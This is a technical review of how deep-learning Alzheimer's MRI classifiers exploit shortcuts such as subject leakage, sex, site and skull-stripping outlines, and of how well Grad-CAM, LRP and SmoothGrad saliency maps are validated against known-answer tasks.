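ADNI scans the same people repeatedly. *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) uses a subset with 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy controls. Suppose someone split such a collection at random by scan, using 70% for training. If a patient has six scans and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set is $1-0.3^5$, or more than 99%.

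The network could then learn to recognise individuals, perhaps by their cortical folds, and recall each person's diagnosis. It would do well on the test scans without having learned anything about the disease, and a faithful map of the features it used would still highlight brain tissue.

To prevent this, researchers have to put all of a person's scans on the same side of the split, as Tinauer and colleagues did. If they cut the scans into slices, each person's slices have to stay together too. If they don't do this, accuracy drops sharply once the split is redone by person. When a paper reports only one split, an accuracy near 100% is a reason to check whether that split was by person. Slimi and colleagues reported 99.58% on ADNI slices, far above the 82% average of Tinauer and colleagues' best network, though the tasks and images also differ.

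### Matching patients and controls

Even with a clean split, patients and controls may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. Achara and colleagues first tested whether networks could recognise sex and race from skull-stripped scans. On three datasets, including ADNI, the networks reached F1 scores (which account for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.87 to 0.94 for sex. For race, the scores were 0.97 to 0.99 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants, who were far fewer.

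They then built training sets from ADNI in which one sex supplied most of the patients and the other most of the controls, and reversed the pattern in the test set. These networks did much worse than networks whose training and test sets had the same balance. Performance generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones, as one would expect if the networks partly used sex to guess the diagnosis. The drop was smaller when they did the same with race, but ADNI has too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance. Some of the decline may instead have occurred because the networks saw too few examples of the rare combinations to learn what they look like.

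To look for the shortcut in the maps, Achara and colleagues ranked brain regions by their saliency. They subtracted the ranks in the balanced network from those in the biased network, and also from those in a network trained to recognise sex. The two sets of differences had correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 across two sex experiments and two types of network. However, even three unrelated rankings with equal spread would give a correlation of 0.5, because both sets contain the same balanced ranks. A permutation test that allowed for this overlap was significant for both types of network in one sex experiment and for neither in the other, so the drop in performance is better evidence of the shortcut than the maps are.

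These experiments show what networks can do with an extreme imbalance, not what a typical classifier does. *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) estimated how a disease classifier would perform if a given attribute were absent from the images. Removing sex changed performance by only 0.004, so the classifier was probably not using it.

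Matching patients and controls helps only with the characteristics that are matched. Tinauer and colleagues matched their groups for age (a mean of 75.3 for patients and 75.1 for controls) and sex, but not for scanning site. Researchers can detect a failure of matching by reporting accuracy separately for each combination of diagnosis and a characteristic such as sex. If a network finds most men with Alzheimer's disease, misses many women with it and wrongly flags many healthy men, it is probably using sex to predict diagnosis.

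### Changing the preprocessing

If a network has learned the signs of a disease, small changes in how researchers prepare the scans shouldn't change its results much. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, originally titled *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, tests this in detail. The original title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that it was responding to unintended cues from its questioner.

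Tinauer and colleagues prepared the 1,980 scans in eight ways. They first warped each head to a standard template, then stripped the skull in four of the versions and kept it in the other four. In each set of four, one version kept the normal shades of grey and three were black and white. To make the black-and-white versions, they turned every voxel above a chosen brightness white and the rest black, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. The three thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter.

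They trained a small convolutional network on each version up to 30 times, with ten random splits and three sets of starting weights, and computed LRP maps for the best run. The table gives the mean accuracies and compares each map with the map from greyscale skull-stripped scans. The comparison uses the brightest voxels that together hold 40% of each map's relevance. Overlap is the number of voxels highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in at least one.

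| Version of the scans | Accuracy, whole head | Accuracy, skull-stripped | Map overlap, whole head | Map overlap, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.06 | 1 (the same map) |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Skull-stripping raised the accuracy on greyscale scans by about ten percentage points. It also almost completely changed where the relevance lay. The greyscale maps with and without skull-stripping had an overlap of 0.06, or 0.01 for only the top 10% of relevance. On the skull-stripped scans, much of the relevance lay along the boundary of the brain.

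Once the skull was removed, converting the scans to black and white made little difference. At the lowest threshold, nearly all the tissue inside the brain mask stays white, so the network receives little more than a silhouette, yet it still reached 78%. Its map correlated at 0.58 with the greyscale map. Each test set had only about 54 people, and accuracy typically varied by four or five points between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. But the contrast between grey and white matter is clearly not necessary for most of the accuracy.

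The silhouette result is stronger evidence than the maps because it doesn't depend on an explanation method. LRP can highlight places that a network does not use. Maps can also follow strong edges whatever the model has learned, and skull-stripping creates a very strong edge.

In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection*, skull-stripping also raised the balanced accuracy of an MRI classifier, from 78.2% to 82.0%. The paper attributes improvements of this kind to the model's focus on relevant anatomy. A model that used the outline created by skull-stripping would improve too, so accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

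### Brain outlines and real atrophy

Tinauer and colleagues call the reliance on the outline a shortcut. Their results show that the outline is enough to classify most scans and suggest that the greyscale network used it. The results do not establish why the outlines of patients and controls differ, and there are at least three possible reasons.

Atrophy can change the shape of the brain mask, and warping to a template removes only some of this difference. An earlier study, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022), classified patients using only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. This simple model reached 82% balanced accuracy, as good as the study's best ordinary network. Crude measures of tissue loss can therefore account for this level of performance.

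The results from whole-head scans at the highest threshold also favour atrophy as an explanation. The network reached 78% on these scans without a brain mask, so it evidently did not need an artificial outline to come close to 82%. At this threshold the networks also drew on the ventricles and hippocampus.

The software may also draw the mask differently around a shrunken brain, or around one that looks blurred because the patient moved. The outline would then be associated with the disease without measuring it reliably. Site could also contribute, since the groups were not matched for it.

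Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, show that brain shape can be a shortcut. Networks used it to identify which database a scan came from, even when shape was not clinically relevant. If a study took its patients from one database and its controls from another, a network could therefore diagnose people by brain shape.

Wargnier Dauchelle and colleagues removed the effect with a deformable registration that aligns the contours of the brains, whereas standard pipelines often stop at affine registration. In dementia research, however, aligning the contours may also erase real atrophy at the surface. Other kinds of local warping may not be enough to remove the effect, since the scans used by Tinauer and colleagues had already been nonlinearly registered.

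A team that finds relevance along the rim of the brain can test whether the network is responding to atrophy or to the edge left by skull-stripping. It can skull-strip the test scans with different software, or trim a voxel or two from the edge of every mask. If the predictions change a lot, the network depends on where the software places the edge. If they hardly change, and the network's score closely follows independently measured brain volume, atrophy is the better explanation.

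### Predicting site and sex from the same features

Unwanted information can come from the collection site as well as from preprocessing, because sites differ in scanners, settings and the people they recruit. These differences are easy to detect. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2021) pooled 35,320 brain scans from 17 studies and identified which study a scan came from with 71.5% accuracy.

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, measured how much site information a network adds. The scans came from ABIDE, two collections assembled for autism research. Rahbar froze networks that others had trained on medical images and fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to their internal features. In the deepest layer, the probes scored about 0.95 at predicting which of six sites had produced a scan, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network with random weights did just as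 well, as did the raw image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. The shrunken image scored only 0.33 at predicting sex.

Adjusting the features for age, sex and diagnosis hardly reduced the result. Rahbar did not remove the skulls, align the heads or correct uneven brightness, so some of the signal may come from features that a standard dementia pipeline would remove. But functional connectomes from the same collection also predicted site, at 0.81.

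Researchers can check a dementia classifier by training probes to predict site and sex from the features the network uses for diagnosis. The probes need the same two controls, a network with random weights and the raw image. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a high probe score reflects something the network learned or only information already in the scan.

Even with the controls, a successful probe shows only that site information is available, not that the diagnosis depends on it. Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) raise this second question in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, where they ask whether a network trained to detect the disease is really detecting the site. One way to find out is to compute accuracy within each site. Suppose two sites scan equal numbers of people, and 80% are patients at one site and 20% at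 the other. A network that recognises only the site will be right 80% of the time overall, but its balanced accuracy within each site will be 50%. A network fails this check if its overall accuracy is much higher than its balanced accuracy within each site.

Researchers often try to remove site effects by harmonisation, which statistically adjusts measurements from different sites to make them comparable. A common method, ComBat, adjusts the mean and spread of each measurement. Rahbar cites evidence that a simple linear classifier can sometimes still identify the site afterwards, and that harmonisation can remove information about the individual. So researchers need to rerun the probes and recompute the within-site accuracies on the harmonised data.

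### Testing on outside data

A shortcut that works in one collection will often fail in another. Tinauer and colleagues tested their ADNI networks on Austrian scans from their own university. The network for whole-head greyscale scans stayed at about 72%, while the one for skull-stripped scans fell from 82% to 73%, losing nearly all the advantage of skull-stripping. Two of the three black-and-white skull-stripped versions performed close to chance.

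This failure counts against the idea that the outline gave the networks a robust measure of atrophy, but it doesn't prove that the outline contained no information about atrophy. Skull-stripping shifted the brain-volume counts between the two cohorts, which could cause errors in a network that had learned to judge tissue loss by the size of the mask. The distinction matters little for clinical use, because the network fails either way, but it matters for understanding what the network learned.

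A good result on outside data is also less conclusive if the new data contain the same shortcut. For example, if patients are older than controls in both datasets, a network that has learned to use age will do well on both. The most useful outside datasets are those where the suspected shortcut is absent or would lead to the wrong answer, as in the reversed test sets of Achara and colleagues.

### Forcing the network to look inside the brain

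When a check reveals a shortcut, researchers can try to train the model not to use it. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) did this by making the heatmap part of the training objective. They used scans of 128 patients and 290 controls from a single scanner. For networks trained without this change, the heatmaps showed most of the relevance on the scalp and skull in whole-head scans, and near the surface of the brain in skull-stripped scans.

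Relevance on the skull is not necessarily a mistake, since head size can act as a suppressor. But the researchers wanted a network that relied on brain tissue, so they minimised

$$-\sum_c y_c\log \hat y_c-\sum_v R_vM_v$$

The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where $y_c$ is the true label for class $c$ and $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability. In the second sum, $R_v$ is the relevance of voxel $v$, computed with a version of LRP, and $M_v$ is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. Because the total relevance is fixed, rewarding relevance inside the brain also reduces relevance outside it. The team then accepted only networks with at least 90% of their relevance inside the brain.

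With affine registration, ordinary networks reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on whole heads and 79% on skull-stripped scans, while the guided networks reached 86% on whole heads. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team selected and evaluated its models on the same held-out people. But the guided networks did better than ordinary ones under all three types of registration the team tested, so the method may well have stopped them from using irrelevant features.

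The conference abstract *Increasing Feature Sparsity in Alzheimer's Disease Classification with Relevance-Guided Deep Learning* states that relevance-guided training "forces the feature identification to focus on the parenchyma only" (the brain tissue) and "therefore" gives physiologically more plausible results. But the network was trained and selected to have relevance inside the brain, so finding it there afterwards is no evidence that the network would have relied on brain tissue without that constraint. Training may also have changed the relevance map more than it changed what the network uses. Altering the scalp in the test scans and checking whether the predictions change would help settle this.

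The mask covered the whole brain, so it did not dictate where inside the brain the relevance should go. The concentration of the guided maps on deep tissue beside the ventricles is therefore a finding, although the penalty may have contributed by pushing relevance away from the brain's edge. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues suggest several explanations, including enlarged ventricles, white matter hyperintensities and iron deposits. They also mention gadolinium, a contrast agent that can accumulate in the brain after repeated scans. If patients had received more gadolinium than controls, the network could have used this trace of their medical care as a shortcut, and the map would still have been entirely inside the brain.

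## Choosing an explanation method by testing it where the answer is known

When a saliency map looks wrong, the model may be relying on something strange, or the explanation method may have failed. Scans from an ordinary study can't show which, because nobody knows what the model used. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) includes an example from a large pretrained model, ViT3D, whose average Grad-CAM map had a bright spot at one side edge of the image for nearly every type of scan. The model may have learned a shortcut, or Grad-CAM may have produced the spot by itself. The paper acknowledges that its maps "cannot establish causality".

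One way to test an explanation method is to train a network on a task where the useful information sits in a known place. If the explanation method's map highlights somewhere else, the method is probably at fault. Some researchers have done this by drawing artificial lesions into scans, but a network may detect a drawn lesion quite differently from how it detects real anatomy. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues instead used unaltered scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank and changed what the network had to predict.

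### Making one region the only useful part of the scan

UK Biobank supplies measurements of many brain regions, such as the volume of the left hippocampus. Predicting one of these is not a task with a known answer, because brain measurements vary together. People with large brains tend to have large versions of most structures, and ageing shrinks many structures at once. A network could therefore estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the ventricles, which are easier to see. A map that highlighted the ventricles might then correctly show what the network used.

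Siegel and colleagues removed the shared variation in four steps:

1. They gathered measurements of many regions (99 for targets deep in the brain, 444 for targets in the cortex) and dropped every one related to the target. For the left hippocampus, they dropped the volume and brightness of both hippocampi.
2. They used principal component analysis to summarise the remaining measurements as components. Each component captures one way in which many regions vary together, such as overall brain size.
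3. They predicted the target from the first $K$ components by linear regression and kept the residual, the part that the regression could not predict.
4. They raised $K$ until the voxels correlated with the residual were concentrated in the target region, which they judged by eye.

For a person $i$ with measurement $y_i$ and component scores $p_{ik}$, the new prediction target is

$$r_i=y_i-\Big(b_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k\,p_{ik}\Big)$$

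A positive $r_i$ means the person's hippocampus is larger than expected from the rest of the brain. Of the voxels that correlated significantly with hippocampal volume, only 11% lay in or near the hippocampus before the correction, compared with 90% afterwards. Deep structures needed 15 to 75 components, and cortical regions needed 100 to 425.

The team made ten such targets and trained a 3D convolutional network (ResNet-50) to predict each one. The networks explained between 27% and 88% of the variance in their targets.

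To check that the information was local, the team trained smaller networks on scans with the target region set to zero. $R^2$ fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus, from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate (a deep structure beside the ventricles), and to 0.00 for seven other targets. For the brain stem, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so a map that highlights other places for this target could still be right.

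### Tasks with more than one correct region

Diseases usually affect several regions, so Siegel and colleagues also invented two "artificial diseases". In one, a patient is anyone with a thick postcentral gyrus (a strip of cortex that processes touch) and a small hippocampus, after the correction for the rest of the brain. "Thick" means above the 60th percentile and "small" means at or below the 40th. The team left out everyone between those percentiles on either measure. The other disease combines a large gyrus rectus, at the base of the frontal lobe, with a small caudate.

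About a quarter of the remaining 29,000 people counted as patients, so a network that labeled everyone healthy would be right about 75% of the time. The trained networks reached 83% for the disease involving the caudate and 80% for the one involving the hippocampus, so they had learned some of the rule, but perhaps not all of it. The second network could have relied mainly on the hippocampus, since the single-region networks predicted hippocampal volume much better than postcentral thickness. A faithful map of such a network would leave out the postcentral gyrus, and the test would wrongly treat that as an error in the explanation method.

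A third kind of task used real damage. The network predicted a person's volume of white matter hyperintensities from a FLAIR scan, a type of MRI on which these lesions look bright, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. A correct explanation should highlight that person's own lesions, which software had marked in a mask. This task is the closest to clinical work, but the correct explanation is less certain than in the single-region tasks. The team did not correct lesion volume for the rest of the brain, so a network could gain some accuracy from related signs, such as enlarged ventricles.

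### Three ways to score a map

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the correct region $G$:

$$\text{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{v\in G}|R_v|}{\sum_{v}|R_v|}$$

Here $R_v$ is the score of voxel $v$. If a map has 40% of its mass inside a region that fills 1% of the brain, its RMA is 0.40. A map with the same score everywhere would have an RMA of 0.01, so 0.40 is 40 times the chance level. The average voxel inside the region scores about 66 times as much as the average voxel outside it, because the relative averages are 0.40/0.01 = 40 inside and 0.60/0.99 ≈ 0.61 outside.

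This is a good result if the other 60% is spread thinly over the brain. But if it all sits in one other structure of the same size, that structure will look brighter than the correct one. The RMA is 0.40 in both cases, so it needs to be read alongside other scores.

The true positive rate is the percentage of people for whom the correct region ranks among the top three. Siegel and colleagues ranked regions by the 99th percentile of the voxel scores inside each one. A large region can then rank high even if only part of it has high scores, and a single stray voxel can't push a small region to the top. With about 100 regions, a random ranking would place the correct one in the top three about 3% of the time.

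The false positive rate is the percentage of people whose map has a bright spot far from the correct region. The team extended the region by 2 cm in every direction and took the 99th percentile of the scores inside this enlarged area. A map was a false positive if even one voxel outside the area had a higher score. High scores within 2 cm of the correct region did not count as errors.

Before scoring, the team took absolute values, smoothed each map slightly and removed everything below its 99th percentile. The RMA therefore describes only the highest 1% of values in each map. Because absolute values have no sign, the test did not check whether a method gets the direction of an effect right.

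### What each method found

The table gives the published rates for eight of the ten targets. Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer, as is standard. The LRP column gives the range across four common sets of propagation rules.

| Target | Correct region in top three: Grad-CAM | Correct region in top three: SmoothGrad | Distant false positive: LRP | Distant false positive: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
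| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

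Averaged over these targets, Grad-CAM found the correct region in 38% of cases and SmoothGrad in 99%. Grad-CAM was also erratic, usually finding the caudate but never the putamen, a neighbouring structure of similar size. Sharper maps from earlier layers did not help overall. Maps from the next earlier group of layers found the hippocampus in 65% of cases but the caudate in only 8%, averaging 23% across all targets.

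LRP's maps looked sharp, but they often showed widespread patterns, frequently on both sides of the brain, for tasks that depended on one small region. A reader could easily mistake such a pattern for the distributed effect of a disease. LRP's average false positive rate was between 36% and 56%, depending on the LRP rules, compared with 4% for SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad also had a significantly higher RMA, averaged over tasks, than every version of Grad-CAM and LRP, and it did best at locating individual lesions. The study's colour charts may exaggerate the gaps in RMA, because the team rescaled each row so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. The rates in the table are not rescaled in this way.

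For dementia research, the most important row is the hippocampus. If the hippocampus is dark on a Grad-CAM map, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, since Grad-CAM usually missed the hippocampus even when it was the only region that could have been useful. Yet Grad-CAM and its close relatives are the most common methods in this field. Siegel and colleagues counted how often explanation methods were used in the brain-imaging studies covered by two earlier reviews. One review had 23 uses of the Grad-CAM family, five of LRP and none of SmoothGrad. The other had nine uses of the Grad-CAM family, three of LRP and one of SmoothGrad.

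### Why Grad-CAM and LRP may fail on brain scans

Siegel and colleagues suspect that researchers designed and tuned these methods for photographs. In a photograph of a dog, edges form ears and legs, which form a dog that fills much of the picture. The late layers of a network respond to the whole dog, so a coarse map of a late layer shows where it is. A white matter lesion is only a patch of unusually bright voxels. The network may detect it in an early layer, and the coarse late layer may blur it away.

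Another possible cause is that Grad-CAM discards negative values. When a network predicts a volume, evidence that the structure is small is as useful as evidence that it is large. The team did not test this explanation.

They raise the same concern about the usual LRP rules. Suppose that a unit receives +3 from one input and −2 from another, so its output is 1, and it has a relevance of 1 to pass back. The rules divide this relevance differently:

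| Rule | To the input that contributed +3 | To the input that contributed −2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, the basic rule | +3 | −2 |
| z⁺, which keeps only positive contributions | +1 | 0 |
| α2β1, which doubles the positive share and subtracts the negative share | +2 | −1 |

All three conserve the total of 1, so conservation does not show that a map is correct. Under z⁺, an input that lowered the output gets no relevance. Conversely, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that under some LRP rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance.

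Siegel and colleagues also suggest that z⁺ and α2β1 pull relevance towards sharp edges, such as the borders of the ventricles and brain stem, and that voxels with extreme brightness magnify the effect. Their results give some support to the role of brightness. Two of the four rule sets use a "flat" rule, which ignores voxel brightness, in the first layer. The flat rule lowered the average false positive rate from 54% to 36% with α2β1, and from 56% to 42% with z⁺. But it also blurs the map, and the blurring alone could have removed some false positives.

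### The reversed ranking on photographs

To test whether the methods suit photographs better, the team ran them on a 2D ResNet-50, using 7,769 object masks for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. LRP and Grad-CAM now had high RMA scores, and SmoothGrad did comparatively badly.

The reversal is good evidence that success on photographs does not carry over to brain scans. It is weaker evidence that LRP and Grad-CAM explain photographs correctly, because a network may also use the background, which an object mask leaves out. A method that simply highlights the main object would score well even if the network had relied partly on the background.

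*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compared LRP maps for a network's first choice of class with maps for its second choice on 200 photographs. Every LRP rule it tested except LRP-0 ranked the pixels in almost the same order for both classes. Such maps can highlight the object without showing much about why the network preferred one label to the other.

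Input × Gradient, which Siegel and colleagues treat as equivalent to LRP-0, performed well on the brain scans. They conclude that LRP's principle of passing relevance backwards is sound but that its rule sets need adapting. This defence is reasonable but narrow, because the version of LRP that worked is equivalent to a gradient method. The evidence does not yet show that LRP offers anything for brain scans that gradients don't.

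Rules designed for MRI might change that. *Interpretability of deep neural networks* proposes three new rules for networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease, and a test with known answers would be a natural way to judge them. Meanwhile, a paper with LRP maps should at least name and justify the rules it uses for each layer, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends for the earth sciences.

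The team chose SmoothGrad over Input × Gradient based on both scores and interpretation. Input × Gradient measures contributions relative to an image of zeros, which is an odd comparison because zero in a brain scan usually means there is no tissue. DeepLift, which also did fairly well, compares the scan with a reference image, and researchers have no obvious way to choose one. SmoothGrad needs only small random changes to the scan. The team used 20 noisy copies and the software's default noise level of 0.1.

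### How far the results can be trusted

The known answer is less exact than the scores suggest. The blacked-out area covered the target region plus a margin, which the study gives as 2 cm in one passage and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 2 cm, the check shows only that the useful information lay within 2 cm of the region. The false positive rate allows for this, but the RMA used a margin of only 2 mm.

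The two thickness targets are the most doubtful of the eight in the table. After the correction, 60% of the correlated voxels for the postcentral gyrus and 52% for the insular gyrus lay near the target, compared with at least 90% for the other six. LRP had its highest false positive rates on these two thickness targets.

Some relevance outside the region could also be faithful, because the network may use the rest of the brain as a suppressor when it estimates the size of a hippocampus. Blacking out the hippocampus cannot reveal this, since a suppressor cannot predict the size on its own. But SmoothGrad should also highlight regions used in this way, and it rarely did, so suppressors probably don't explain most of LRP's false positives. They also wouldn't explain why Grad-CAM missed the target.

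A larger problem is that these targets are unlike dementia. In Alzheimer's disease, the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex shrink together, so a network can get much the same information from any of them. The correction deliberately removes this overlap, so SmoothGrad's success does not show how it divides credit between regions that carry similar information. Most of the tasks also involved predicting a number rather than a diagnosis, so only the artificial diseases came close to testing whether SmoothGrad misses a region when a classifier's score has levelled off.

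Most of the networks were also trained on more than 35,000 scans, all from one model of scanner, whereas a typical dementia study has a few hundred or a few thousand people from many sites. The team repeated the main analysis with a second convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and found the same pattern. No independent group appears to have repeated the test.

Other comparisons of methods use weaker standards. Shaikh and colleagues describe one in which Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual scan, was more stable than Grad-CAM and LRP. Its maps also agreed better with known signs of Alzheimer's disease, but such agreement shows only that the maps are plausible.

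*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) applied eight explanation methods to scans from UK Biobank and ADNI and examined seven ways of scoring the maps automatically. Only one score, robustness, consistently tracked measured anatomy and radiologists' judgements. Robustness measures how similar the maps stay when researchers retrain the network from different random starting weights. It takes little compute and is worth reporting, but it cannot replace testing against a known answer, since an edge detector, which ignores the network, would score very well.

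### Transformers and functional MRI

Siegel and colleagues tested no transformers, and results from other fields suggest that their ranking of explanation methods may not hold for transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks for ordinary photographs, including several kinds of transformer. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably apply to transformers. Attention rollout gave stable maps but located objects poorly, and it worked on only one of the transformer designs. *HiLRP* (2026), which compared 14 methods on ten networks, also found that no existing method was reliable for every family of transformers.

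The choice of score also matters. In Nishankar and colleagues' comparison, Grad-CAM and related methods did best when the correct answer was a rectangle drawn around the object. Scoring against exact outlines showed that most of this advantage was an artefact of the loose rectangles.

Explanation methods can be tested on MRI scans of brain tumours because experts can outline the tumours. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) trained six networks to classify tumours and compared the networks' explanation maps with 165 expert outlines. The tumours filled 1.6% of the image on average. For Grad-CAM and two related methods, the share of the maps' mass inside the tumour was 0.25 to 6.2 times what chance would give, so even the best had only about 10% of its mass there.

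The three networks with a standard transformer design had 33–42% of their Grad-CAM mass in the outer tenth of the image. The two convolutional networks and a transformer with a more local design had less than 4% there. When Asare removed the brain and left only the background, accuracy fell close to chance in most of the networks, so they probably did not rely on the border. This makes it more likely that the bright spot at the edge of the ViT3D maps was at least partly an artefact of Grad-CAM. But an expert outline shows where the tumour is, and a network could also use swelling or displaced tissue around it, so part of the mismatch between the maps and the outline may correctly reflect what the network used. Asare did not include SmoothGrad.

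There is even less evidence for functional MRI. *MAC-Net* (2026) predicts cognitive test scores from brain activity during tasks. Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and Input × Gradient agreed closely on which of its inputs mattered most. The paper warns that this agreement does not establish biological validity, since all three methods use gradients of the same model and the same reference point. It also warns that importance can shift between strongly correlated inputs without much change in the predictions. This is likely to be a serious problem in connectomes, where thousands of connections rise and fall together.

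Researchers at the University of Tübingen plan to extend the tests to more types of network and publish tools and guidelines through the project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, which runs until the end of 2028. For now, SmoothGrad is the best-supported choice for convolutional networks on structural scans, but transformers and connectome models have no comparable default.

### Running a small version on one's own model

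*Signal or noise?* (2026), an evaluation of heatmaps for electrocardiograms, recommends supporting heatmaps with sanity checks designed for the task. A research group with a dementia classifier can design such checks by reusing the most useful parts of the UK Biobank test.

1. Pick two or three regions. One should be central to the claim that the group wants to make, such as the hippocampus. Another should be far away and differ in contrast, such as the postcentral gyrus.
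2. Correct each region's measurement for the rest of the brain. The group should fit the components and the regression on the training participants only. With a few hundred people, it can afford perhaps ten or twenty components, so the correction will be rougher than in UK Biobank.
3. Train the classifier's own architecture, with the same preprocessing, to predict each corrected measurement. If the network cannot do this on new people, its maps have no known answer and the test has to stop there. Starting from a network trained on a larger public collection may help.
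4. Black out the region and train again. Accuracy should collapse. It should survive when the group blacks out an area of the same size elsewhere. The blacked-out area must have the same shape for everyone, because a hole that follows each person's own hippocampus would reveal its volume.
5. Compute maps with every method under consideration, and score them with the three measures above. RMA is easiest to interpret when divided by the share of the brain that the region fills. The group should also score the hippocampus maps against the postcentral region and the other way round. A method that scores well on the wrong region is highlighting it for some other reason.
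6. Add a classification task by combining two corrected measurements into an artificial disease, since the real model is a classifier. The group should check that the network uses both regions, for example by blacking out one at a time.

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a method finds the correct region in 45 of 50 people, its true success rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. Repeating the training from several random starting points is also worthwhile, because all 50 maps come from one network.

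The group should use these results to choose the method and its settings before computing any map of the dementia classifier. If no method passes, the group would do better to publish no map and rely on direct experiments, such as removing the hippocampus from the scans and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy falls.

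## Testing whether a map reflects what the model learned

An explanation method that passes a test with known answers can still highlight a part of the scan that is unrelated to the disease. The highlight may be correct, because the best possible model may need that part as a suppressor, just as it may need head size to adjust the volume of the hippocampus.

### A worked example with head size

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) that suppressors can mislead people even when the model is a simple weighted sum. A version of their argument for dementia needs only two measurements, both expressed as deviations from the average:

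$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

Here $x_1$ is hippocampal volume, which depends on the disease effect ($z$) and head size ($d$), and $x_2$ is head size. Assume $z$ and $d$ are independent and each has a variance of 1. The model's task is to estimate $z$.

Two people can have the same hippocampal volume, $x_1=-1$, for different reasons. One has a small head and no disease ($d=-1$, $z=0$), and the other has an average head and a shrunken hippocampus ($d=0$, $z=-1$). Hippocampal volume alone can't distinguish them, and across the population it explains only half of the variance in $z$. The model $x_1-x_2$ equals $z$ exactly for everyone. It gives head size a weight of −1, although head size alone is useless for estimating $z$.

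The gradient of this model is (1, −1) for every person, so SmoothGrad also gives (1, −1). Once researchers take absolute values, head size and the hippocampus look equally important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematically how a range of explanation methods behave on a similar problem. Most of them gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

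Suppressors get weight even when they remove only some of the noise. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, a paper on statistics in epidemiology, gives the standardised weight of a second predictor as

$$\beta_2=\frac{r_{y2}-r_{12}\,r_{y1}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

where $r_{y1}$ and $r_{y2}$ are the correlations of the two predictors with the outcome, and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. If hippocampal volume correlates at 0.5 with both the outcome and head size, and head size doesn't correlate with the outcome, the weights are 0.67 for the hippocampus and −0.33 for head size.

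Misread weights have also led to a dispute over published research. Price and colleagues studied young adults with and without a history of childhood maltreatment, using a model that combined brain measurements with age, gender, scanning site, socioeconomic status, cognitive functioning and psychopathology. They concluded from the weights that maltreatment is associated with specific alterations of the cortex. In *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) objected that the results contain no information about the unique association between brain structure and maltreatment. A model like this can give a brain measurement weight merely because it helps correct one of the other variables.

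### Turning weights into a pattern

The 2014 paper also offers a correction for linear models. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which used it to find the cortical areas that contributed to a speech decoder, gives the formula

$$a=\Sigma_x\,w\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the measurements, and the last term divides by the variance of the model's output. In the head-size example that variance is 1, so the result is

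$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the true pattern, because the disease affects the hippocampus and not head size.

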